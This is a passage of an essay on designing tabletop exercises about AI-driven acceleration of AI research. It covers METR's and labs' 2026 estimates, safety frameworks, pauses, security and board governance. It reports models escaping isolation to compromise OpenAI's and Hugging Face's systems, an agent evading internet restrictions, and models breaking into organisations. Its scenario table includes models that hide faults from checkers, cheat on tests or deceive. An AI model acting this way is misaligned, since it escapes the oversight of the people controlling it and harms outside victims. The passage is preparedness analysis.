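METR's estimate is the most thorough. Its staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, interviewed about fifteen people and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) sets out the main numbers. Anthropic combines many test scores into one capability index, which has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, either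 because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to such tests than other companies' models. METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration and is confident that faster growth in training computation does not explain it.

Sceptics have two good objections. Salvaggio applies the point about computer-checked answers to METR's tests, and adds that labs now train their models by rewarding such answers. Scores could then rise faster than the ability to do research. METR accepts part of this. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR warned that the speed-up might not extend to "messy" tasks that are harder to define, and that the earlier period may have been unusually slow, which would make the speed-up look larger than it is.

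The other objection comes from Hyperdimensional, a newsletter whose author works at OpenAI and writes in a personal capacity. It distinguishes weak recursion, in which a technology helps people make more and better versions of it, from strong recursion, in which the technology plans and builds its successor alone. Iron tools helped smiths make more iron, for example, but nobody expected runaway growth in iron production. METR measured progress on "well-specified" tasks, and Hyperdimensional suggests that people probably did most of the specifying. It adds that METR ruled out only the computation used for training. Labs have also enormously increased the computation they use to run finished models, which is the kind AI research assistants need.

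This second objection is persuasive about the cause of the speed-up but much less so about the danger. Research that moves twice as fast leaves half as much time for safety work, whether a person or a model chose the tasks. But the point about computation is useful to players, because if the speed-up depends on running thousands of AI assistants, a lab could slow down by rationing them. It is therefore more useful for a player to ask how much the lab spends on running models than to ask for another test score.

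Anthropic had the right to remove non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a statement in which Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defends the removal. He accepts that it makes METR's work harder to check, but argues that the details are commercially sensitive and would show other labs how to go faster. His argument is reasonable, but the removal leaves everyone outside the company relying on METR's judgement. An exercise can reproduce this situation by giving the head of research a full document, and the directors and the official the same document with the important paragraphs blacked out. Evaluators then record who asks for the missing paragraphs and whether they get them.

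A smaller episode from August shows how much the wording of an inject matters. In a public risk report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR also read a private version, in which Anthropic was more hesitant. The company's central estimate was just below 2, and it conceded that the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in that version. Although the two statements are consistent, a director will probably go on to the next agenda item after reading "not yet by a factor of 2", but probably not after reading "1.97, and possibly more".

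In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. This is the most alarming of the figures if a player extends a line through the two points. A sceptic would point out that Anthropic's own models supplied the ratings behind the estimate, and that a share of the work is not a measure of speed. By Amdahl's law, if AI did 26% of the work instantly and the rest went at its old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times faster. The real effect may well be larger, because AI also helps people with the work they lead themselves. Anthropic's staff told METR that this kind of help was still the main source of the speed-up.

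Staff polls give much higher numbers. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees using the best internal model rated themselves about twelve times as productive as they would be without AI. METR treated this as very weak evidence because people had answered informal polls with little thought, and because individual productivity is not the same as the company's productivity. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its sample size, its framing and the difficulty of getting well-calibrated answers. The twelvefold figure would still make a good inject because it is vivid, and if the group repeats it an hour later, they have failed to weigh the evidence behind it.

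On 2 November Anthropic said in the amended prospectus for its share sale that it "may imminently meet" its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI. The definition comes from the company's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy. Infobae's *Claude ya escribe el 90% del código de Anthropic* (2026) quotes a qualification that the estimate rests on expectations about future models, not on current ones. Sceptics can discount the statement because a prospectus lists risks partly to protect the company from lawsuits, and because a company about to sell shares has an interest in sounding powerful.

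METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considered it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Ajeya Cotra of METR went further and wrote that the threshold for dramatic acceleration seemed to have been crossed. Informed people read the same policy, looked at similar data and disagreed about whether the condition had been met. A lab has to agree that a threshold has been crossed before it can do what it promised to do at that point. A scenario can test this by giving two players the lab's actual rule and a number right at the threshold.

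In October, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) seemed to contradict all this. It reported no significant end-to-end speed-up of the company's AI research (summarised in a Russian article, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, 2026). AI wrote more than 75% of the company's production code, but about 88% of changes still needed human edits, and people still chose the directions, designed the experiments and worked out what had gone wrong in training. Google's internal index, built from 92 tests, had grown by 0.118 points a month since April, compared with 0.091 before, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the same week, Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said that the company was getting onto the path of recursive self-improvement.

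Google's result contradicts METR's less than it seems to. Dividing 0.118 by 0.091 gives 1.3, the low end of the range that METR considered believable for Anthropic. "Not significant" means that Google could not rule out chance, so there may still have been a real change. The finding about the speed of research also relied on a survey of twelve senior staff, and METR's doubts about surveys apply to reassuring answers as much as to alarming ones. The two labs used different indexes over different periods, so the comparison is unreliable, but a group would be wrong to treat the two results as flatly opposed.

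Google's public wording then changed. At the launch of the next model, Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, said that researchers and models were working together "to advance capabilities faster", according to Hindustan Times' *Two weeks, a new AI frontier*. In an interview at the end of November, reported in Mint's *Google AI models are improving themselves, says DeepMind chief*, Kavukcuoglu credited the faster pace of development to advances in recursive self-improvement. A sceptic would say that the interview was about Google catching up with its rivals and that the phrase was promotional. Kavukcuoglu also used the term more loosely than Anthropic does, to mean models that help develop later models under human oversight. Anthropic reserves it for a system that builds its successor alone. But something may really have changed at Google between October and November.

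A control team could fit most of this into a single turn. The head of research presents a chart showing a pace of 1.9. A rival's safety report finds no significant speed-up, but a few weeks later the rival's chief tells a newspaper that its models are improving themselves. A staff poll gives a factor of twelve. Players cannot resolve the conflict by waiting, because a better number may not arrive before they have to decide. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the relevant capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

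### Choosing scenarios without betting on a forecast

An organiser still has to decide which future to play, and expert opinion offers little help because experts disagree. Some staff at the leading labs expect full recursive self-improvement within a year, while according to Hyperdimensional there is almost no evidence that strong recursion has begun. Choosing the most likely scenario is risky even when experts agree. The British government kept pandemic influenza at the top of its risk register from 2008 to 2020, and the resulting plans did not cover a virus that people could spread without symptoms.

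*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) proposes choosing scenarios for their variety, regardless of likelihood. The planner first chooses three questions about the future, each with two possible answers, such as whether the harm is intended or unintended. The answers can be combined in eight ways, and the planner writes one scenario for each combination. If several scenarios fit the same combination, the planner uses the most severe. Mengesha and colleagues did this for four classes of danger: loss of control over AI, concentration of power, AI-assisted biological attacks and AI-assisted cyber attacks.

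Declaring the axes is meant to expose hidden bias. Twelve of the fifteen national planning scenarios that FEMA once used were about terrorism, and the list of capabilities drawn from them was skewed towards terrorism too. Exercises about an intelligence explosion have an obvious bias as well, because their organisers tend to believe in it and will write scenario after scenario in which the explosion is real.

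The table applies the method to an intelligence explosion, using illustrative axes and stories. The axes are whether the speed-up is real, whether one lab or several have it, and whether the models behave as their developers intend.

| Speed-up | Labs | Models | What is really happening |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real | One | As intended | A lab pulls a year ahead of its rivals and has to decide what to do with the lead |
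| Real | One | Not as intended | The model speeds up research and hides faults in its successor from the staff who check it |
| Real | Several | As intended | Two labs accelerate together, and each learns about the other from the press |
| Real | Several | Not as intended | Both labs find signs of deception, and neither wants to stop first |
| Apparent | One | As intended | A large delivery of chips lifts the scores once, and staff credit the AI |
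| Apparent | One | Not as intended | The model has learned to cheat on the lab's tests |
| Apparent | Several | As intended | A new training method gives every lab the same single jump |
| Apparent | Several | Not as intended | Models at several labs exploit the same flaw in a public test, and a government prepares to act on the scores |

No chief executive will be available for eight days. An organiser who has two half-days, or two similar groups, learns most from a pair of scenarios that differ on one axis and begin with the same evidence. If the decisions are the same in both, the players did not find or did not use the information that distinguished the scenarios. An organiser with a single day can choose the scenario at random, which at least stops the players from guessing it from the organiser's known opinions.

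Mengesha and colleagues then asked what a government would need to be able to do in each scenario. They listed 65 capabilities, each pairing an action with a target, such as containing a deployed model. Raters judged whether a capability would apply, whether the government could use it in time and whether anything else could replace it, and only then scored its effectiveness and side effects. In the loss-of-control scenarios, up to 12 of the 13 capabilities rated so far had no substitute, so a single missing capability could make the whole response fail. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked near the top under almost every decision rule the researchers tried.

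These results are weak. The team covered only 13 of the 65 capabilities, rated each at most twice and did the rating itself, and it describes the numbers as illustrative. Its scenarios also fit a future of rapid take-off better than one of slow progress, so declaring the axes did not fully remove the bias. More ratings would not fix another limit, which is that the method varies only what the planner thought to make an axis. The table above, for instance, has no axis for how much the government knows. Because the method counts every combination equally, it is good for finding gaps in a plan but poor for deciding how much to spend on closing them.

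The most useful result for exercise writers may be a side finding that scenarios within one class of danger differed from each other about as much as the classes did. If that holds up, an organiser who runs three exercises on "loss of control" and changes only the name of the model will test much less than they would with three different loss-of-control scenarios.

### Why some alarms should be false

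Half the scenarios in the table are false alarms. They are worth keeping, although an organiser under pressure to shorten the exercise will want to cut them first because a day on which nothing was wrong sounds like a waste of a chief executive's time. Without them, a group that stops all research whenever it sees a frightening chart will do as well as one that weighs the evidence carefully. False alarms also expose players who have been through several exercises and, because they expect an explosion, have stopped examining the charts.

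Real warnings are likely to be ambiguous in this way. To use invented numbers, suppose that 20 out of every 100 apparent jumps in research speed are the start of a lasting acceleration, and that a lab's warning system goes off for 90% of those and 30% of the others. It would then give 18 true alarms and 24 false ones, so any given alarm would have a 43% chance of being true. Stopping may still be the right response to a 43% chance of an intelligence explosion. But players who feel certain at that point are overconfident, and an exercise with only real alarms would reward them for it.

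The false alarm has to be good enough to fool sensible people, and several recent cases can serve as models. METR (2025) ran a randomised trial with experienced programmers working on their own open-source projects. They took 19% longer to finish a task with the AI tools of early 2025, but believed the tools were making them faster. Those tools are long out of date, so the result is weak evidence about today's. But it shows that skilled people can be wrong as a group about whether a tool speeds them up or slows them down, which makes enthusiastic staff a realistic source of error.

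Total growth can also accelerate when none of its parts do, because the fastest-growing part becomes a larger share of the total. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that the combined revenue of the leading AI companies grew 3.2 times in 2024, 4.7 times in 2025 and at an annual rate of 8 times in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing at a steady 3 to 4 times a year and Anthropic at about 10 times, and the total sped up as Anthropic became a larger part of it. Similarly, if one company starts with revenue of 90 and triples it every year, while another starts at 10 and grows tenfold every year, their combined revenue grows 3.7 times in the first year, 4.9 in the second and 6.9 in the third. A capability index that mixes fast-improving skills with slow ones could mislead a board in a similar way.

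The acceleration could also be real but have a different cause. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, found that progress sped up on three of its four measures, but not the fourth, when labs introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Several things changed in the same few months, including how much computation the models used to produce an answer. A scenario based on this would present players with a real jump in capability that does not feed back into faster research. This may be the most instructive case, because a lab might need new safeguards for the more capable model even though there is no intelligence explosion to stop.

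A false alarm is fair only if the players could have discovered that it was false. The writer should include at least one piece of evidence that would show this and that players can request, such as the record of chip deliveries, the scores on messy tasks or the same chart drawn from a different starting date. The control team also needs to write down what is really happening and seal the record before play begins. Otherwise the team will be tempted to make the alarm real when the players ignore it, and nobody will be able to judge the decisions afterwards. Players who pause a training run over a false alarm have not necessarily failed, provided that they asked for the evidence and considered the downsides of pausing.

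Some scenarios should have the opposite flaw and give no clear alarm during a real acceleration. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* quotes METR's judgement that Anthropic's public report in August "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the data it uses to judge the pace arrive late, so it might recognise a significant acceleration only after it has happened. The control team can imitate this delay by releasing every chart two months late in scenario time. With s = 2 and g = 2, players in month eleven would see the chart for month nine, which shows 2.0 former years of progress, when the lab has already made 3.7.

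## What lab leadership would have to decide

When a lab's chief executive sees such a chart, however late, a handful of people inside the company make the first decisions. The board can overrule them, but they can act the same day. They would have to decide whether to let the newest model do AI research, how much computing power to move to safety work, whether to slow or stop training, how to secure the model, whom to tell, and what to do if a rival is close behind. OpenAI and Anthropic both faced versions of these decisions in 2026, so there is some evidence of how their leaders behave under pressure.

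### The rules they would start from

Each leading lab has a safety framework that covers AI-driven research. Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), a model has crossed the threshold if either of two findings holds. The first is that models could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a cost within a factor of five. The second is a "dramatic acceleration", which requires progress to run at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and twice the rate Anthropic would otherwise expect. Automation must also plausibly have caused much of the doubling, and the trend must look likely to speed up further.

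Doubling the rate of progress is a stricter condition than it sounds because improvements multiply. If computing power and better algorithms together used to make a training run nine times as effective each year, doubling that rate would make it 81 times as effective each year, not 18.

The July revision also covers a case that would make a good question for players: whether steady progress counts as dramatic acceleration if the head of research reports that it would have halved without AI. Anthropic decided that it does not, since whatever is slowing research down might continue to cancel the speed-up. A group that knows its own policy should find this answer quickly.

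The comparison below uses the April 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and the September 2025 edition of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*. Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup* reports that OpenAI is rewriting its framework, so an organiser should give players the edition in force on the day of the exercise.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
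|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Models could replace the whole research staff, or progress doubles and AI is plausibly a main cause | "High": the model is worth a capable mid-career engineer as an assistant to every researcher. "Critical": fully automated research, shown by a superhuman AI researcher or by a generation of progress in a fifth of the 2024 time, sustained for several months | AI has substantially accelerated AI progress, or could do all the work of any team improving AI at comparable cost |
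| Who decides | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | The chief executive or a delegate, advised by an internal safety group | Internal governance bodies |
| What must follow | A risk analysis, outside review if the public version hides important facts, and delay only in some competitive situations | High: stronger security. Critical: a halt until OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | Stronger security, and a reasoned safety case before release or large-scale internal use |

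These triggers would go off at very different times. In the fast scenario described earlier, research starts at twice its old pace and each step doubles the pace again. Anthropic's trigger, a doubling, could therefore apply from the first day. Research does not pass five times its old pace until month nine, and the explosion is over by month twelve, so OpenAI's "several months" might run out at about the time the explosion ends. OpenAI's other test, for a superhuman AI researcher, could be met sooner.

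Only OpenAI's top level, Critical, calls for an outright halt, which ends once the company has specified safeguards. The company reached that level in September for cybersecurity, but not for self-improvement. *Path to Astra* describes Astra as OpenAI's first model at the Critical level and sets out stronger safeguards for releasing it. Players who assume that a Critical rating means a halt would misunderstand how OpenAI has applied it.

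Anthropic gives itself 30 days to publish an analysis after determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks than those it has already analysed in public. The fourth step of the fast scenario lasts about 23 days, so the lab could have a better model before it published the analysis of the old one. The 30 days start only when leaders make the determination, which gives them a reason to delay it. Evaluators should record both when the evidence arrived and when the players made the determination.

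### Anthropic's promise to pause

Critics say that Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause in version 3 of its policy, adopted in February 2026. Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, makes this charge in a list that thezvi reproduces. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, makes it too in *Leading figures condemn Anthropic for reckless race to recursive self-improvement* (2026), and also accuses the company of removing tripwires.

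The charge is mostly right. Anthropic's own change log describes the 2024 edition as keeping a commitment not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards. Version 3 separates what Anthropic will do regardless of others from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic says of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally", arguing that if one developer paused while others carried on, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The policy also used to have a lower threshold, for models that could do all the work of an entry-level researcher. Version 3.4 has only the higher threshold, though it notes that adding lower ones may be sensible.

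But the old promise, in the 2025 edition of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy*, let the company reduce the risk by interim means instead of stopping when a model needed safeguards that were not ready. The new policy still contains a promise to delay. If Anthropic has or will soon have a model past the research threshold, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will hold back development as needed until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. The promise lapses if Anthropic stops believing that it has a significant lead. If every competitor that will soon have such a model has strong safety measures, Anthropic promises to delay until it matches them. In other cases it "would strongly consider" pausing.

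According to thezvi, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defended the change to Calvin as necessary flexibility. A commenter on *responsible scaling policy v3* recalls Anthropic staff describing the old policy as an explicit commitment that people should hold the company to, so it is understandable that some felt misled.

In an exercise, a lab has therefore promised to delay if it is in the lead, but not if it is in a close race.

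### Letting a new model do AI research

Leaders would first have to decide whether to let staff use a new model. This decision is easy to miss because staff often start using a model long before customers see it. Leaders would have test scores, records of the model's behaviour in training and reports from the systems that monitor it. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a safety review before a model moves from sandboxed research to use by employees, and another before release. OpenAI also checks how "monitorable" a model is, meaning how reliably monitors can detect mistakes or unsafe behaviour from its reasoning and actions.

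But by this stage, AI systems may have produced much of the evidence. Anthropic's policy recommends treating key evidence as suspect at this level because models might have manipulated it. A good player asks who or what ran the tests, and whether anyone can repeat the important ones without the model's help.

Under a rule Anthropic adopted in November, it must wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. Reuters' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving* reports that Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days for the whole industry.

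*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) calculates that a 14-day wait at each step would delay superintelligence by 37 days, because research would carry on with the best model already in use, which is only slightly worse. If the lab did nothing during each wait, the first five steps of the fast scenario would take 13.9 months, compared with 11.6 months without waits. Research could also never exceed about 26 times its old pace, because no step could be shorter than 14 days.

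They used a model built by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The project's Eli Lifland gives similar figures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). He estimates that keeping up a 14-day wait throughout the take-off would delay full automation of AI research by a median of about two weeks, and automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four. Because both estimates come from the same model, their agreement is little extra evidence for either. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds the offer inadequate almost beyond words. That seems too harsh for something Anthropic calls an experiment, and Lifland thinks the practice of waiting has some value in itself. Still, 37 days is about a tenth of a year, and Amodei (2026) had argued in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that an extra year or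 two could greatly reduce the risk.

The rule also exempts safety work, and Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the company itself decides what counts as safety research and what counts as capability research. The control team can test this on day three of the wait by having a researcher ask to use the new model to make monitoring software run twice as fast, using a technique that would also speed up training. The group handles this well if it appoints someone outside the research team to decide and records the reason, and badly if it approves the request just because it mentions monitoring.

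### Moving computing power to safety work

In 2026 the labs announced more about moving staff to safety work than about giving it more computing power. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic had already transferred dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards and was adding more than 100, including senior team leaders. The first group came mainly from teams that train and run models, so the transfer probably slows capability work as well as helping safety. But safety researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and it matters more relative to headcount as AI assistants do more of the research.

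Suppose a lab gives 5% of its computing power to safety work, and AI then makes its other research eight times faster. Progress that used to take a year now takes about six weeks, so it comes with only six weeks of safety work. To keep the same amount of safety work per unit of progress, the lab would have to raise the share to 40%. This estimate is crude because taking that much computing power from other research would slow it down. It also assumes that AI does not speed up safety research. If AI speeds up both equally, 5% remains enough. Lifland considers the labs' plans for automating safety research "nebulous", so players should have to justify assuming an equal speedup. A good question for the head of research is which safety experiments finished sooner last month because of AI.

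Lifland would rather cap the computing power that labs spend on AI research than block models that reach a threshold without enough safety progress. A cap has a practical advantage, both in an exercise and in reality, because an evaluator can count chips without first deciding whether the model is dangerous.

Leaders have to commit computing to safety research early, because an experiment that needs six weeks of computing can't inform a decision due in three. A good decision specifies the share of chips safety research will get, the project that will lose them and the date they will move. Taking chips from customers cuts revenue immediately, so leaders will be tempted to promise safety "more resources" without saying whose.

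### Slowing or stopping training

"Pausing" can mean many things, and the labs' 2026 decisions were mostly narrow:

| Decision | What stopped | What could carry on |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, after the July break-in | Training runs that did not meet new safety requirements | Runs that met them |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and other running of its most capable models with tools | Work without tools, and work with weaker models |
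| OpenAI, September | The release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Work on other models |
| Anthropic, announced in November | The start of pretraining, the first stage of training, for its next model | Other research, and existing products |
| Anthropic, November | Capability research with a new model for 14 days | The same research with older models |

The July break-in happened while OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability with reduced safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, the models got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of the company's own research systems and of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Amelia Glaese, OpenAI's vice-president of research and safety, said afterwards that training runs had to meet the new requirements and that staff could not proceed for "as long as it takes to get there".

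Two months later, a research agent got round internet restrictions again, this time to contact an outside chatbot. Freedom Bunker's *Planning For Pitchforks* (2026), a weak source, reports that by 25 September OpenAI had paused the use of tools by its most capable models while it checked the fixes. OpenAI has since confirmed that it paused internal training, but did not give these details. On 28 September it halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra because its own researchers had raised concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*.

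Anthropic's delay is different in that no incident prompted it, according to Amodei. The company moved pretraining from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and will extend it if progress on safety and security falls short. This is a good form of decision because it states a date and a condition for starting again. It would be better if someone other than the company judged whether the condition had been met. Tech Trenches points out that outsiders saw neither the original November date nor the start of the work, and that Anthropic's October prospectus had already told investors about a delay of more than a month. Anthropic's new embedded evaluators, who have nearly the same access as employees, could presumably check.

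In Lifland's model, delaying one training run by six weeks postpones dangerous AI by a median of only 2 to 3 days, because research continues while the run waits. Lifland thinks this is a slight underestimate. The figure comes from a single model, and Lifland favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, but the reasoning is sound even if the true number is ten days. A control team could apply the estimate directly by giving players who delay one run and change nothing else three more days on the scenario's clock, plus whatever safety work they staffed in the meantime.

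That work may be the better reason for the delay. Amodei has written that calls for a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could say what to do with the extra time. Players who order a pause should have to answer the same question, and "until we understand what is going on" is a poor answer without a list of experiments.

Leaders would usually have only the ambiguous charts described earlier. The pace rises while they delay a stop, but a mistaken stop loses the lab its position in the market. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* quotes Amodei on "costly delays". Yet WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher on the day of the announcement. Index funds had to buy the shares that day, so the rise is poor evidence that investors like delays,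 but investors did not panic at a short one.

Over the year, leaders have been willing to stop a particular activity for a limited time, usually after something has gone wrong. Only the 14-day wait is a direct response to accelerating research. No decision in the table stopped AI research as a whole. Amodei still calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, but says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that it could not build AI safely. Before play begins in an exercise, the chief executive should be asked to write down what evidence would lead to that belief.

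Stopping a model may be easier than deciding to stop it. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, says that OpenAI can stop a model's output in research work within 35 seconds of an instruction. A drill can check that response time, but the tabletop has to find out how many hours pass before anyone gives the instruction.

### Securing the model

Security means preventing theft of the model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) and keeping the model out of systems it should not touch. Since July, OpenAI has trained frontier models without live internet access, separated them from the underlying computers, and had its strongest models look for ways out. Anthropic has built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and is replacing outside software with its own.

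Anthropic also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. This number works well as an inject because players could conclude either that the security team has been thorough or that the systems were full of holes and still are. Good players will ask how serious the issues were and how many new ones the team finds each week, because they can't tell which conclusion is right without knowing both.

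Anthropic recommends that a lab past the research threshold be able to withstand malicious insiders and the strongest attackers outside any credible safety regime, including states. The recommendation covers even the chief executive, whose access the lab would restrict or monitor. In an exercise, a chief executive would be asked to sign a limit on their own power in front of the colleagues who would have to enforce it.

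Timing is hard to judge because tighter security slows researchers down every day, while its benefit is invisible if it works. If moving the model takes three months, as in the earlier example, leaders have to give the order while the model still seems manageable. The typical mistake would be to wait until the turn when a theft is already under way before raising security for the first time. A group can also err by locking the model down so fast that the staff who study its faults lose access.

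### Whom to tell, and when

Companies took different lengths of time to disclose the 2026 incidents. Hugging Face detected the July intrusion about a week before OpenAI announced that its own models were responsible. Anthropic announced at the end of July that it had reviewed 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Google reported similar events from May only in September, after an inquiry by the Wall Street Journal. KTVU's list of these dates does not show when each company first knew, so it cannot prove that any of them withheld the news. Players could still reasonably ask which of these timetables they would want to defend.

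Reporting quickly also has dangers. Calvin's list includes a letter in which Anthropic told Congress that its incidents were "best understood" as the result of a misconfiguration, not of misaligned goals. The company later walked this back. Reporting the incidents early would have been fine, but Anthropic also gave a cause before it could support one.

A sudden acceleration in research is harder to disclose than a break-in because there is no victim to notify and no obvious moment when it happened. Anthropic's policy addresses a small part of this problem. After the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve a risk report, they promptly share it with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, the company's outside oversight body, and at least 200 employees see it unredacted. Leaders would still have to decide when to call a government official, what to tell rivals, and how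 to do either without revealing the method behind the acceleration. A listed company would also need to consult its lawyers, since the news could move its share price.

During the exercise, a good message to an official might be, "Our research may have doubled in speed. We are about 60% confident, we do not know why, and we will call again on Friday." This gives the official something to act on and commits the lab to a second call. A group that handles this badly spends the turn polishing a statement. Evaluators can compare groups by recording the scenario date on which someone outside the company first learns anything about the possible speedup.

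### When a rival is close

Axios' *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario* (2026) describes the basic problem as a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone gains if all labs slow down but a lab that slows down alone may fall behind. In July, OpenAI and Anthropic supported a call for governments to coordinate a slowdown. Both companies said they had held back work over safety concerns, and both resumed it once they had new safeguards.

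Leaders rarely know how close a rival is, because they can see its released models but not those it is holding back. Amodei's rule of thumb is that American labs are seldom more than a few months apart and seldom more than six to twelve months ahead of Chinese models. With leads that short, six weeks is a real concession. There is at least one case of a lab knowingly giving up some of its lead for the sake of caution. Amodei has said that Anthropic probably lost a significant part of a lead of several months by withholding its Mythos models from general release between February and June.

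During an intelligence explosion, a lab that paused would give up more progress than it would at the old pace. In the fast scenario, a lab makes about four months' worth of progress at the old pace in its first two months, and 1.7 years' worth between months nine and eleven. A two-month lead therefore matters little at the beginning and a great deal near the end, so the pressure to keep going is greatest when stopping would matter most. The lab in front could pause for a few weeks and stay ahead, but it would need to be sure of its lead, and it hardly ever is.

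A pair of scenarios like those described earlier can show whether the leaders are acting on principle or on their guesses about the rival. One group is told that the nearest competitor is nine months behind, and another that it is two weeks behind. If both groups carry on, the rival was not the reason, even if the players say in the debrief that it was. If only the group with the long lead stops, this fits Anthropic's present policy, and the board has learned how much safety depends on the company's position in the market.

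Lab leadership decides badly if it treats a rumour about the rival as fact and races in response. It would do better to try to change the situation, for instance by offering to let an outside evaluator confirm a pause if the rival accepts the same. Amodei warns that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult and need government support, so the control team should have an answer ready for players who try to coordinate. The team playing the rival must be free to refuse the offer, or to accept it and cheat.

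### What the labs rehearse now

Little is public about the exercises the labs already run. Ya Libnan's *AI companies plot “the day after”* (2026), which reprints an Axios report of 9 October, describes executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies privately playing through a public and political revolt after an AI catastrophe. They expect the trigger to be a cyberattack that cuts off banking, the internet, power or water. They also assume Congress will move fast against the industry, and their planning focuses mainly on educating its members beforehand. OpenAI's exercises cover a range of scenarios, so they may go beyond this one. Anthropic declined to comment.

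Preparing for a revolt is sensible, and some of that preparation would also help in an intelligence explosion, particularly knowing whom to call. But a revolt exercise tests a different skill. In the revolt scenario, the harm has already happened, everyone agrees that something went wrong, and the players try to influence how other people respond. Leaders deciding whether to slow down have no disaster to cite as a reason, disagree about whether anything unusual is happening, and have to give up something of their own. A company could do very well in the revolt exercise by issuing a statement within an hour and briefing every senator, without anyone asking whether to stop the training run.

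The labs could fix this with little extra work by starting the same scenario two months earlier. In the first turn, the players would see a rising capability index and a report that an agent had bypassed its restrictions, and they would have to decide how to respond while no one outside the lab was angry yet. If the cyberattack still came in the third turn, they would face Congress with their earlier decisions on the record.

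## What boards and trustees could decide, and how fast

If a chief executive decides to continue a training run, the board of directors is normally the only body inside the company that can overrule the decision. It can dismiss the chief executive and appoint someone who will stop the run, but this takes time, and in the fast scenario described earlier the fourth step lasts about 23 days and the fifth about 11. An exercise therefore has to distinguish a board's formal power, which is everything the law and the company's charter allow it to do, from its usable power, which is what it could do within days against the wishes of the people who run the lab.

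### Five things a board needs

Usable power has five parts, and evaluators can measure each of them.

| What the board needs | What evaluators can record |
|---|---|
| Notice and quorum | Hours between one director asking for a meeting and enough directors joining it |
| Information that does not come only from the chief executive | How many of the facts that directors relied on came from someone whose job the chief executive does not control |
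| A clear decision right | Whether the directors, the chief executive and the head of infrastructure, asked separately, name the same body as able to stop a training run |
| Means of enforcement | Time between the vote and the moment the computers stop, and who outside management confirms it |
| Freedom from financial interest | What each voter stands to gain or lose, declared before play |

A board may fail to reach a quorum at short notice. Under Delaware law, which governs many American companies, a quorum is normally a majority of all the seats on the board, including empty ones, so a board with seven seats needs four directors. If each director has a 70% chance of answering the phone within an hour on a Sunday, a full board has an 87% chance of reaching a quorum in that hour, and a board with one empty seat has a 74% chance. The directors could also act by email without meeting, but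 only if they all consent, so a chief executive who sits on the board can prevent this by not replying.

A board that is strong on four of the parts can still fail because of the fifth, as OpenAI's directors found out.

### Five days at OpenAI

In November 2023, OpenAI's board tested its own power without planning to. It was the board of the nonprofit that controlled the company, and its directors had no duty to increase profits for shareholders.

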